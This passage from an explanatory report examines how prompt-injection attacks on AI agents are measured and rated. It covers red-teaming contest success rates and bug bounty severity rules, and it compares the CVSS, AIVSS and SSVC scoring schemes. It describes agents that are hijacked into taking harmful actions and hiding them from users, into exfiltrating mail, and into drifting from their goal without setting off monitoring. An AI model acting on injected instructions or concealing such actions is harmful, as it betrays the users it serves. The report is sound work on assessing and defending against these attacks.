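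In the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 8.5% is the product of two rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the required conditions in about 53% of those cases (0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 8.5%). The 8.5% therefore includes only about half of the harmful actions. The rest matter less if the user can still undo them.

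An attack can also stay hidden because the agent does what the user asked. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that makes attacks succeed about a tenth as often. In 75 of the 140 attacks that still worked in one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a software environment, and a file in the project claimed that the tests required an extra piece of code with weak cryptography. The agent repaired the environment and added the code.

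Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks with a single exchange, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know much less, but they could fail hundreds of times on a private copy of a product, then send the victim only the email that worked. The overall success rate doesn't account for this. When the team replayed successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If the victim's setup is similar to the attacker's copy, the chance of success could be far above 0.5%.

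This also affects the example with 10,000 emails. If they all contain the same tested text, nearly all may succeed or nearly all may fail, so 200 successes would be an average over very different outcomes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true.

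Agents that used tools such as email and shopping services failed most often, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.51% for coding agents. But a coding agent that can run commands on a company's servers may do more damage in one failure than a shopping agent does in ten, so the danger should not be ranked by failure rate alone. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, with scenarios that aim at irreversible harm such as destroyed data and unintended payments.

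### Success rates in different products

Some developers now publish attack success rates for each *surface*, the setting in which a product uses the model, such as a web browser or a coding tool. The rates appear in *system cards*, which report developers' tests of a new model. VentureBeat describes the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was released in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives its figures for browser agents and for a general Gray Swan test.

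| Model | Surface or test | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
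| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 went from no failures to failing most of the time when the surface changed, so a single attack success rate for the model would have been badly wrong for at least one product. The surface also affects how much an attacker gains from a success, which these rates don't measure. The screen-operating agent might be signed in to a bank or working on an empty test machine.

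The software around a model can also change how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier browser agent running Opus 4.5, improved safeguards reduced the success rate from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%. The attacker could adapt and had 100 tries in each environment.

Resistance to injection has improved during 2026. In the Gray Swan test, the rate for Opus 5 was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated, so a company worried about dishonest employees would learn little from the injection results.

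The zero for browser agents is impressive, but Anthropic reported it about its own model, and it doesn't prove that attacks never work. If attacks had a true success rate of *r* and each of the 129 scenarios were one independent try, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *r*)^129. This is still 5% when *r* is about 2.3%, so a rate that high would be unlikely but possible. At that rate, 10,000 hostile web pages would misdirect 230 agents. The zero is stronger evidence if the attacker had many tries in each scenario, but it is weaker evidence about attacks unlike those in the test, as the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's evaluation showed.

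## How do companies rate the same weakness in different products?

Software companies use severity ratings to decide which flaws to fix first. An attack success rate isn't enough for this, because it doesn't measure the damage an attack could do. Many companies also run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outside researchers to report flaws, and they usually pay more for more severe ones. The published rules of these programmes show how much weight each company gives to access, data and trust.

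### Microsoft's ratings for prompt injection

Microsoft introduced a severity classification for AI systems in 2023 and has revised it since. In the 2024 version, Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a specific security impact:

- It is *Critical* if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction.
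- It is *Important* if the attacker can do the same things but needs some interaction, such as a click.
- If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, it is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI.

Applied to the four mail assistants, these rules would probably give the following ratings:

| Version | What the stranger's email achieves | Likely rating |
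|---|---|---|
| A | The summary gives a false total | Content-related issue |
| B | The user clicks a link that carries private mail out | Important |
| B | An image address carries private mail out without a click | Critical |
| C | The user approves a message that sends private mail to the stranger | Important |
| D | The assistant sends private mail without asking | Critical |

The ratings in the table depend on what the assistant can do and whether the user has to take part. They don't depend on how sensitive the stolen mail is, because the rule for injections refers only to "another user's data". Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, so its actual ratings could differ from those in the table.

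The EchoLeak team's simplest attack on Copilot required the employee to click a link, so it would be rated Important under these rules. The final version needed no click, so it would be rated Critical, although both could take the same data. The higher rating gives researchers a reason to keep looking for a version that needs no click. That probably helps Microsoft, since a determined attacker might look for one too.

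Microsoft treated false answers more seriously under its original 2023 rules. It announced them in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which used the term "command injection" and required only that the injected text substantially change the model's behaviour. Microsoft didn't count an attack as a vulnerability if it affected only the attacker. It rated an attack as more severe if the manipulated answer appeared directly to other users or fed into decisions that affected them.

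Under the 2023 rules, the false total in version A could have counted as a vulnerability, because a stranger had manipulated an answer shown to someone else. The 2024 version classifies it as a content issue. The change limited the classification to harm from access and moved harm from believing a false answer to a separate process. Microsoft says it may change its ratings at any time, so it helps to check the latest version before reporting a flaw.

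### Ratings that depend on the data

The 2024 version does consider sensitivity when an attacker uses a model's answers to infer something about the data behind it. In one such attack, *membership inference*, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who can tell that a neighbour's record was included learns that the neighbour has the disease. If the training data were public encyclopedia articles, the same attack would reveal almost nothing. Microsoft rates membership inference Moderate for confidential data and Low for public data.

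| What the attacker infers or extracts | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Sensitive details of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Sensitive facts about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
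| The model's design or its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft classes data as "General" if it is neither confidential nor public. The ratings apply only if the attacker can be confident enough in the result, so a method that is only slightly better than guessing presumably wouldn't qualify.

The ratings in the table reflect Microsoft's interests as well as its users'. Microsoft rates stealing a confidential model as Critical, but extracting another user's confidential input as only Important. A user whose medical question leaked would probably consider the leak at least as serious as the theft of a model.

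Microsoft's 2023 classification listed system prompts among the data whose sensitivity determined the rating. The 2024 version puts extracting a system prompt out of scope, whatever the prompt contains. This makes sense if developers follow the advice not to rely on system prompts for security. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered the company's AI products until October 2025, accepted reports of system prompt extraction if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google's rule seems better suited to developers who have ignored that advice.

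Microsoft's 2024 rating for poisoning, which means tampering with a model during training, depends on who is affected. Poisoning is Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or writes content shown directly to them, and Low if only the attacker is affected. False content can therefore be rated Critical if it comes from a poisoned model, but treated as only a content issue if it comes from a prompt injection.

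Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a poisoned model can mislead all its users, although a poisoned document in a shared collection can also mislead many people, and that appears to count as a content issue under the injection rule. By contrast, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, suggests in its example criteria a Critical rating when an attacker can alter retrieved sources so that every user sees malicious or misleading content.

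### What Red Hat, Google and OpenAI accept

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, rates flaws in the AI models it provides. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the bug bounty Google launched for its AI products in October 2025. OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harmful behaviour that doesn't meet its definition of a security vulnerability, and kept its older Security Bug Bounty.

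| Scheme | What it accepts | What it excludes or sends elsewhere | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | Flaws that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system | Harmful content, which it calls a safety issue | Technical analysis of the flaw, whether or not attackers are using it |
| Google | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive data without the user's approval, theft of a model, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, as content problems | One of the accepted effects, and the product in which it occurs |
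| OpenAI (safety) | Attacks that hijack a victim's agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information | Jailbreaks; access to data or features beyond a user's permissions goes to the security programme | For hijacking, success at least half the time; for other harmful actions, plausible and material harm |

Red Hat's top two ratings are almost the same as Microsoft's. Reading, changing or deleting other users' data is Critical without user interaction and Important with it. But Red Hat rates poisoning through malicious fine-tuning as Low, while Microsoft could rate it as Critical. Red Hat supplies models that its customers build into their own products, so it may not know whose decisions a poisoned model would affect. A bank that used the model to assess loans would have good reason to raise the rating.

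Google's exclusion of prompt injections seems to cover only those that change what the model writes, since an injection can also cause effects that Google accepts, such as a change to a victim's account. Google's earlier rules were clearer. Under them, Google accepted injections that changed a victim's account or belongings without the victim seeing, and those that influenced decisions directly affecting victims. It excluded false or forbidden content that people produced in their own sessions.

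Google also pays different amounts for the same attack in different products. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or the main office applications, and up to $15,000 in a standard product, such as the developer tool AI Studio. For theft of sensitive data, the limit is $15,000 in both groups and $10,000 in Google's other products. These groups are only a rough guide to access, because two features of the same office application can have very different permissions.

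### What a reporter has to prove

OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time, which excludes some dangerous attacks. An email that hijacks an agent only 10% of the time wouldn't qualify, even though an attacker who sent it to 10,000 users would hijack about 1,000 agents.

Requiring a reliable attack makes it easier to check a repair. Suppose an attack works half the time and engineers try it ten times after changing the software. If the change did nothing, all ten attempts would fail in only about one in a thousand such checks (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). If the attack works 2% of the time, all ten attempts would fail in about 82% of checks even if the flaw were still there, and the engineers would need about 340 attempts to be as sure as in the first case. A company could accept less reliable attacks if it automated these checks, but the checks would cost more.

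According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, reports to OpenAI's safety programme must also describe problems with clear steps for repairing them, and the company won't pay for suggestions about general product improvements. Researchers must use their own test accounts as victims, so they can show that an attack works on those accounts but not how many real users would fall for it.

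This requirement favours flaws in the software around the model. A researcher who finds an image address that leaks data can recommend blocking it. But if the researcher finds that users believe nearly everything an assistant tells them, the fix might be to redesign the whole product, which closely resembles a general improvement.

The size of a reward is a poor guide to severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for most critical flaws in its core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, before bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker read users' messages. Bonuses for a recent feature, a good report and the researcher's loyalty can raise a $100,000 reward to $171,925, but none of these makes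 the flaw more harmful. Before the increase, researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

### Content issues

Google keeps content problems out of its bug bounty. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, say that people should instead report them through the feedback button in each product, because it records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A model's tendency to give bad medical advice has no single faulty line of code that a security engineer could repair, as they often could with a faulty link filter.

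Other companies draw a similar line. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that make AI products. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies, and 36% had no way for outsiders to report a vulnerability at all. The paper gives the share of policies that put each kind of problem in scope, apparently counting only those that mention it:

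| Kind of problem | Share in scope |
|---|---|
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Invented facts | 17% |

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies, and found that most concerned content safety. This suggests that bug bounties exclude much of the harm the public sees. It doesn't prove that companies have their priorities wrong, because the incidents came from a database to which journalists and users contribute, and they notice an offensive answer much more easily than a silent theft of data.

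Sending content issues elsewhere is reasonable only if somebody there judges their severity. Some companies have begun to do this for jailbreaks. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* describes a separate programme paying for jailbreaks that consistently get past a model's safeguards on biology. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed a shared severity scale for jailbreaks in June 2026 and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

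Neither addresses the false warning in Gemini's email summaries, because that attack was an injection rather than a jailbreak. Microsoft's 2024 rules would probably treat it as a content issue, even though it could reveal the victim's password to a stranger. OpenAI's safety programme might accept a report of a similar attack on an OpenAI product, because it considers flaws outside its main categories if they create a direct path to user harm and have a specific fix.

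### User interaction as a barrier

Microsoft and Red Hat both lower a rating from Critical to Important if the attack only works when the victim does something. This assumes that users will stop some attacks. How many they stop depends on how much they trust the system, which neither scheme measures. The earlier example with invented numbers showed that requiring a click can prevent most thefts or hardly any, depending on how readily users click, yet the rating would drop by one level in both cases.

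User interaction is also hard to define. EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question, yet Microsoft scored it as needing no user interaction, presumably because asking questions is the normal way to use Copilot. Approving drafts is the normal way to use version C of the mail assistant, but an attack that relied on it would probably be rated one level lower. Approval could matter more under Google's rules, which cover leaks of sensitive data "without user approval". If a user approved a message without noticing the extra recipient, Google might not accept the report at all.

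Companies still have good reasons to treat user interaction as a barrier. Many people ignore suspicious links, and a well-designed approval screen can stop most unsafe requests, as one did in Hossain and colleagues' study. An attack that needs a click also gives someone a chance to notice and report it.

Ratings also have to be quick. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because researchers use AI to find flaws and write about them. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities in its bug bounty for open-source software. It had received a large number of automated reports, many of them invalid, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. An engineer can tell from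 a demonstration whether an attack needs a click, but finding out how many users would click could take an experiment for every report. If engineers guessed instead, they would often disagree. Piao and colleagues note that disputes over severity already frustrate people who report flaws.

The drop from Critical to Important may not delay a repair much either. Microsoft says in its rules for online services that it always prioritizes fixing flaws with either rating. If it does the same for AI systems, trust matters more at the boundary between vulnerabilities and content issues, where a false answer that users are likely to act on gets no severity rating.

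Google's earlier rules suggest a way to take some account of trust without studying users. Google could pay a lower reward if an attack needed *unusual* user interaction, and its estimate of an attack's probability included how likely the victim was to discover it. 0DIN, the Mozilla programme that received the Gemini report, also rates attacks that need no interaction as more severe than those that rely on deceiving someone, and pays nothing if the victim has to paste the attacker's prompt into an agent. Engineers would still have to agree on what is unusual, but only once for each product. An attack would get a lower rating if the user had to paste a stranger's commands into an agent. One that hid an extra recipient in a draft in version C could stay Critical, because approving a draft there is routine.

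## Can a scoring formula account for access and trust?

Company rating tables have only a few levels, so very different products can end up with the same rating. A scoring formula combines more details from the assessor into a number. CVSS does this for software flaws in general. In 2026, OWASP published a formula for AI agents that starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Both formulas partly account for access, but neither measures how readily users believe what a model writes.

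### What CVSS 4.0 measures

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS and released version 4.0 in 2023. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the eleven *base metrics* for which an assessor chooses values. Five describe how hard the attack is, including whether the attacker needs an account and whether anyone else has to take part. The other six describe damage to *confidentiality* (keeping data private), *integrity* (keeping data correct) and *availability* (keeping the system working). The assessor rates each of these six as None, Low or High.

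There are six damage metrics because the assessor rates each kind of damage twice, once for the *vulnerable system*, which contains the flaw, and once for *subsequent systems*, which are any others the attack harms. Earlier versions used a single metric, Scope, to record whether damage spread beyond the flawed product. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming*, people found Scope confusing and hard to measure.

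User interaction can be None, Passive or Active. Tenable describes passive interaction as something a person does without consciously deciding to, such as a routine login. Active interaction is deliberate, such as turning off a security feature.

A resulting score from 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, one from 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and anything from 9.0 is Critical.

### Scoring the mail assistant

In all versions of the mail assistant, the stranger attacks over the internet, needs no account and faces no special obstacles. Suppose the assessor treats the mailbox as part of the vulnerable system and finds no damage to other systems. The remaining choices might look like this:

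| Metric | Version A (summarises pasted text) | Version C (sends with approval) | Version D (sends without asking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | Passive | Active | Passive |
| Confidentiality | None | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | Low | Low |
| Availability | None | None | None |
| Base score | 5.3 (Medium) | 7.0 (High) | 7.1 (High) |

Access to the mailbox and the sending tool raises the score from Medium to High, which seems right. But the user's approval in version C lowers it by only 0.1, because CVSS 4.0 groups similar flaws, gives each group a score that experts agreed on, and then makes small adjustments for individual flaws. Here, attacks that need passive interaction and those that need active interaction fall into the same group.

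CVSS puts attacks that need no user interaction in a more severe group. If the assessor decided that asking for a summary doesn't count as interaction, version D would score 8.8. Microsoft took that view when it scored EchoLeak under an older version of CVSS. That decision would change version D's score by 1.7 points, far more than adding an approval step does.

The assessor also has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. If the assistant is the vulnerable system and the mailbox is a subsequent system, version D scores 6.3 (Medium), although the stranger steals the same mail wherever the assessor draws the boundary. Replacing Scope with separate damage ratings made this choice more explicit, but assessors can still disagree about it.

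None of these values measures user trust. User interaction records whether a person has to act, but not how carefully they act. The false total in version A counts as a Low loss of integrity whether the user spots it or pays the wrong amount.

### Adjusting a score to one company

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity rather than risk, and that companies shouldn't use it alone to assess risk. The base score is meant to be the same wherever the product runs, so both companies running the hotel finder would see the same score for the Semantic Kernel flaw, despite their different setups.

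A company can adjust the score with *environmental metrics*, either by stating how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for a particular system or by replacing a base value that doesn't fit its own setup. *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String* gives an example in which the attacker must be on a neighbouring network rather than anywhere on the internet, and other controls make the attack more complex. A separate threat metric records whether attackers already use the flaw. Rapid7 (2023) explains the labels that show which adjustments a score includes, such as CVSS-B for a base score alone and CVSS-BTE for one with threat and environmental adjustments.

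For version D, a company could make these adjustments:

| What the company decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the base score stands | 7.1 |
| Confidentiality has low importance, because the mailbox belongs to a trainee | 5.7 |
| Confidentiality has high importance, because the mailbox belongs to the finance director | 7.1 |
| Private mail can't leak, because the company has closed every route out | 5.3 |

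The finance director's mailbox scores no higher than the base score because CVSS 4.0 sets importance to high unless the company specifies otherwise. The adjustment can therefore lower the trainee's mailbox score but can't raise the finance director's. Closing every route out lowers the score to version A's, as it should.

A company could also use these metrics to make a crude correction for trust. If it had evidence that its staff approved almost every draft, it could change user interaction in version C from Active to None, which would raise the score from 7.0 to 8.8. But the metric has no setting for staff who catch half of the bad drafts. CVSS also has supplemental metrics for details such as how well a system recovers from an attack, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that these never change the score.

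Even the base score depends on the software around a flaw. *CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a function that decodes GIF images. Code elsewhere in the program can fetch images from the internet, which supports the official rating of the flaw as open to network attack. Someone looking only at the function might assume that the attacker needs access to files on the computer. Similarly, an assessor can't give a prompt injection a base score without knowing which tools and data the product connects to the model.

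### OWASP's formula for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for what an agent can do. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and the security company Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw is dangerous. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, OWASP considers it catastrophic. AIVSS therefore adds an *uplift* to the CVSS score:

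uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

score = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

*C* is the CVSS 4.0 base score, so 10 − *C* is the gap between that score and the maximum. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and determines how much of that gap the agent's abilities fill. *T* is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if nobody has shown an attack. *M* is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. *T* defaults to 0.97 and *M* to 1.00.

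The table lists the ten factors, with the scores from one of OWASP's worked cases and plausible scores for two versions of the mail assistant:

| Factor | What earns a full point | OWASP's case | Version A | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on live systems without approval | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives its actions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
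| Context | Bases decisions on broad information about its surroundings | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in what it does, with weak limits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memories between sessions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex work with other agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
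| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 6.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With the default values, version A rises from 5.3 to 6.4 and version D from 7.1 to 8.5. Version C has the same factors as version D except for autonomy, which is 0, so it rises from 7.0 to 8.2. The gap between C and D grows from 0.1 to 0.3, but both are still rated High.

### How a 2.1 becomes a 7.1

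In OWASP's case, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change an online assistant's goal. The assistant then gives inaccurate answers without setting off any monitoring. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS score of 2.1, which is Low. Adding the uplift of (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 brings the total to 7.08, which rounds to 7.1, or High.

OWASP concludes that the danger comes mainly from the agent rather than the flaw, and recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory instead of focusing on a patch. This advice is useful when an agent has more freedom than it needs. But this agent has no relevant tools, and OWASP scores that factor as 0. Most of the uplift comes from factors such as language, opacity and memory.

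Two of OWASP's choices in this case also look wrong. OWASP rates user interaction as Active because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but the metric covers only people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to take part, the CVSS score is 6.3 instead of 2.1, and the AIVSS score is 8.6.

OWASP also gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. Under OWASP's criteria, an agent gets a full point only if it can change tools or control flow, or write or run code. An agent that can only change its own instructions or settings gets half a point. If the assistant gets half a point and the CVSS score stays at 2.1, the AIVSS score drops to 6.7, which is Medium. If OWASP can misapply its own criteria in a published example, other assessors probably will too.

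### Testing the formula

The effect of an agent's abilities depends on the CVSS score. This table compares an agent that scores 0 on every factor with one that scores 10 in total:

| CVSS score | No agent factors, weak defences | All agent factors, weak defences | All agent factors, strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| 5.3 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| 9.4 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

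An agent's abilities can move a flaw scored 2.1 from Low to Critical, but one scored 9.4 with weak defences is Critical whatever the agent can do. OWASP could fairly defend this for some flaws, because a score of 9.4 often already includes damage to other systems and so accounts for the agent's access. But the rating doesn't help a company with fifty Critical flaws work out which ones affect its most powerful agents.

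The last column shows that no flaw can score above 6.7, which is below High, if the defences count as strong. OWASP chose the 0.67 multiplier because it believes no defence can remove all the risk from an agent, so a strong defence shouldn't lower the score by more than a third. In another OWASP case, an agent shuts off a city's water supply after receiving false data. The flaw scores 9.2 with weak defences and would score 6.1, or Medium, with strong ones. That may be reasonable if the defence almost never fails, but even a very small chance of losing a city's water could deserve more urgency than a Medium rating.

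OWASP says that 0.67 is a provisional value, which the project set by agreement and will adjust as organisations report how well their defences work. A defence counts as "strong" only if the company has tested it and can enforce it consistently in real use. Better data could improve the number, but any fixed value below 0.7 would keep every well-defended flaw out of the High band.

The formula can also count the same access twice. OWASP tells assessors to rate damage to subsequent systems according to everything the agent can reach through its tools, which raises the CVSS score, and the same tools also add points to the uplift. In OWASP's case of an agent with access to internal software development, the connection contributes to High damage ratings for other systems and to two full points in the uplift, one for tools and one for working with other agents. The double counting barely matters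 in this case because the CVSS score is already 9.4, but at a CVSS score of 5.3, each extra point adds almost half a point to the result.

A larger problem is that the formula gives every factor equal weight. OWASP identifies which factors matter most for each kind of risk, but the formula doesn't use this. If the online assistant that scored 7.1 gained broad, powerful tools and nobody revised its CVSS score, its AIVSS score would rise only to 7.8. Access to a company's servers would raise the score no more than a lack of clear records about the agent's reasoning would. Because the formula adds the factors together, it also can't let one condition decide the score, such as stolen data having no way out.

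None of the ten factors measures user trust. The autonomy factor covers whether a person approves the agent's actions, but not whether that person checks them. In OWASP's impersonation case, an attacker uses a convincing fake identity to extort money from a chief executive. The attack depends on the executive believing the fake, but that belief affects the score only through user interaction, which lowers it because the executive has to respond.

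The formula also has no separate factor for data sensitivity. Sensitivity can affect the result through the CVSS confidentiality rating, but the formula uses the base score and leaves out the environmental metrics that distinguish a trainee's mailbox from a finance director's.

### How precise is a score?

OWASP warns against reading too much into the decimals. It says that vulnerabilities scored 9.4 and 9.7 should have the same priority because both are Critical, and that companies shouldn't average scores. The scores rank vulnerabilities, but the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

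This warning is sensible, but it raises doubts about the formula. Subtracting a CVSS score from 10 and multiplying the difference by 0.65 makes sense only if the steps between scores are about equal. OWASP also says that a difference between bands, such as 6.8 and 7.2, is meaningful, but half a point on a single factor can move a score from one band to the other, as self-modification does in the online assistant's case.

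The uplift also narrows the spread of scores. Under CVSS, three of OWASP's ten cases are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. Even a fault that leaves gaps in an agent's logs rises from 5.3 to 8.3. OWASP chose these cases to illustrate serious risks, so a normal list of flaws might be more varied. But if a company rates nearly every flaw High or Critical, those ratings are less useful for deciding what to fix first.

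The uplift does improve some results. CVSS gives the water supply case 6.9, which is Medium, but most people would consider the loss of a city's water more serious than that. AIVSS raises the rating to Critical.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate formula based on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents. The formula adjusts for factors including the setting in which a system operates, and uses repeated simulation to show how much a score might vary. The resulting range is more informative than a single score, but it is reliable only if the assessor has estimated the uncertainty well.

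### Do traditional scores distinguish attacks on language models?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing schemes give different scores to different attacks. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoning. They scored each attack with DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating, SSVC and an older version of CVSS.

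Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, did the scoring. The researchers averaged their scores and reviewed their reasoning. At one point they had to correct Llama for treating the attacker's own actions as user interaction. OWASP appears to make the same mistake in its online assistant case.

For schemes with numerical scores, the researchers used the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A low value means the scores are close together. DREAD's damage ratings varied by less than 10% in five of the seven attack types. For schemes with categories, the researchers used *entropy*, which for categories with shares *p* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. It is zero when every attack falls into the same category. CVSS has four options for where an attacker must be, so the maximum entropy is 2 bits. Of the 56 attacks, 55 were rated "network", so the entropy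 was only about 0.13 bits.

In Mansour Bahar and Wazan's results, several individual metrics hardly distinguish attacks on language models, but the total CVSS scores can still differ a lot. The eight prompt injections scored from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). These results don't fully support their conclusion that existing schemes are inadequate for such attacks.

Low variation doesn't prove that a scheme is wrong, because similar attacks should get similar scores. To test whether the scores were valid, the researchers would have had to compare them with the harm that followed. Averaging three sets of ratings may also have hidden some differences. Most importantly, the researchers scored attack methods without specifying a product, which leaves out much of what CVSS is designed to measure. They recognise this problem and recommend that future schemes consider the system under attack, including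 the sensitivity of its data.

Their study is an early finding about older schemes, and it doesn't cover AIVSS or CVSS 4.0.

### Decision trees instead of numbers

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree. The assessor answers a few questions, such as whether attackers already exploit the flaw and whether they can automate the attack. Each combination of answers leads to a decision about how soon to act, from "defer" to "immediate".

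In a decision tree, a single answer can determine the result. For example, a tree for data theft could put a flaw in the lowest category if private data has no route out. Another branch could depend on what users see before they approve an action. People can inspect each combination of answers and object to it, which is harder with a formula that adds up ten small numbers.

But a decision tree with few outcomes can be too coarse. In Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study, SSVC put seven of the eight prompt injections in the "immediate" category, although their CVSS scores ranged from Medium to Critical.

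OWASP is working on SSVC trees to use alongside AIVSS. One draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, comes from the security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helped to create SSVC. It classifies an agent as a Copilot, a Specialist or a Prime Mover based on three questions:

- How much can it do by itself? (constrained, capable or high leverage)
- How far does it adapt to its surroundings? (isolated, connected or pervasive)
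- How well can people predict and check its behaviour? (verifiable, uncertain or opaque)

Of the 27 possible combinations, 4 lead to Copilot, 16 to Specialist and 7 to Prime Mover. If the mail assistant's behaviour counts as uncertain, version A is a Copilot, while versions C and D are both Specialists. The tree therefore separates the products with very different access, but not the ones that differ only in whether the user approves each message.

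Because the tree lists every combination, readers can easily find odd results and ask for corrections. For example, the tree classifies an agent with constrained power as a Prime Mover if it is also pervasive and opaque, even though the draft defines a Prime Mover as an agent with broad autonomy that can direct other systems.

The draft comes closer than AIVSS to mentioning trust, because it says the predictability question also covers an agent's potential to mislead users. But the three possible answers describe only how well people can trace and verify what the agent does. A persuasive chatbot with excellent logs could therefore count as verifiable even if its users believed every false answer.

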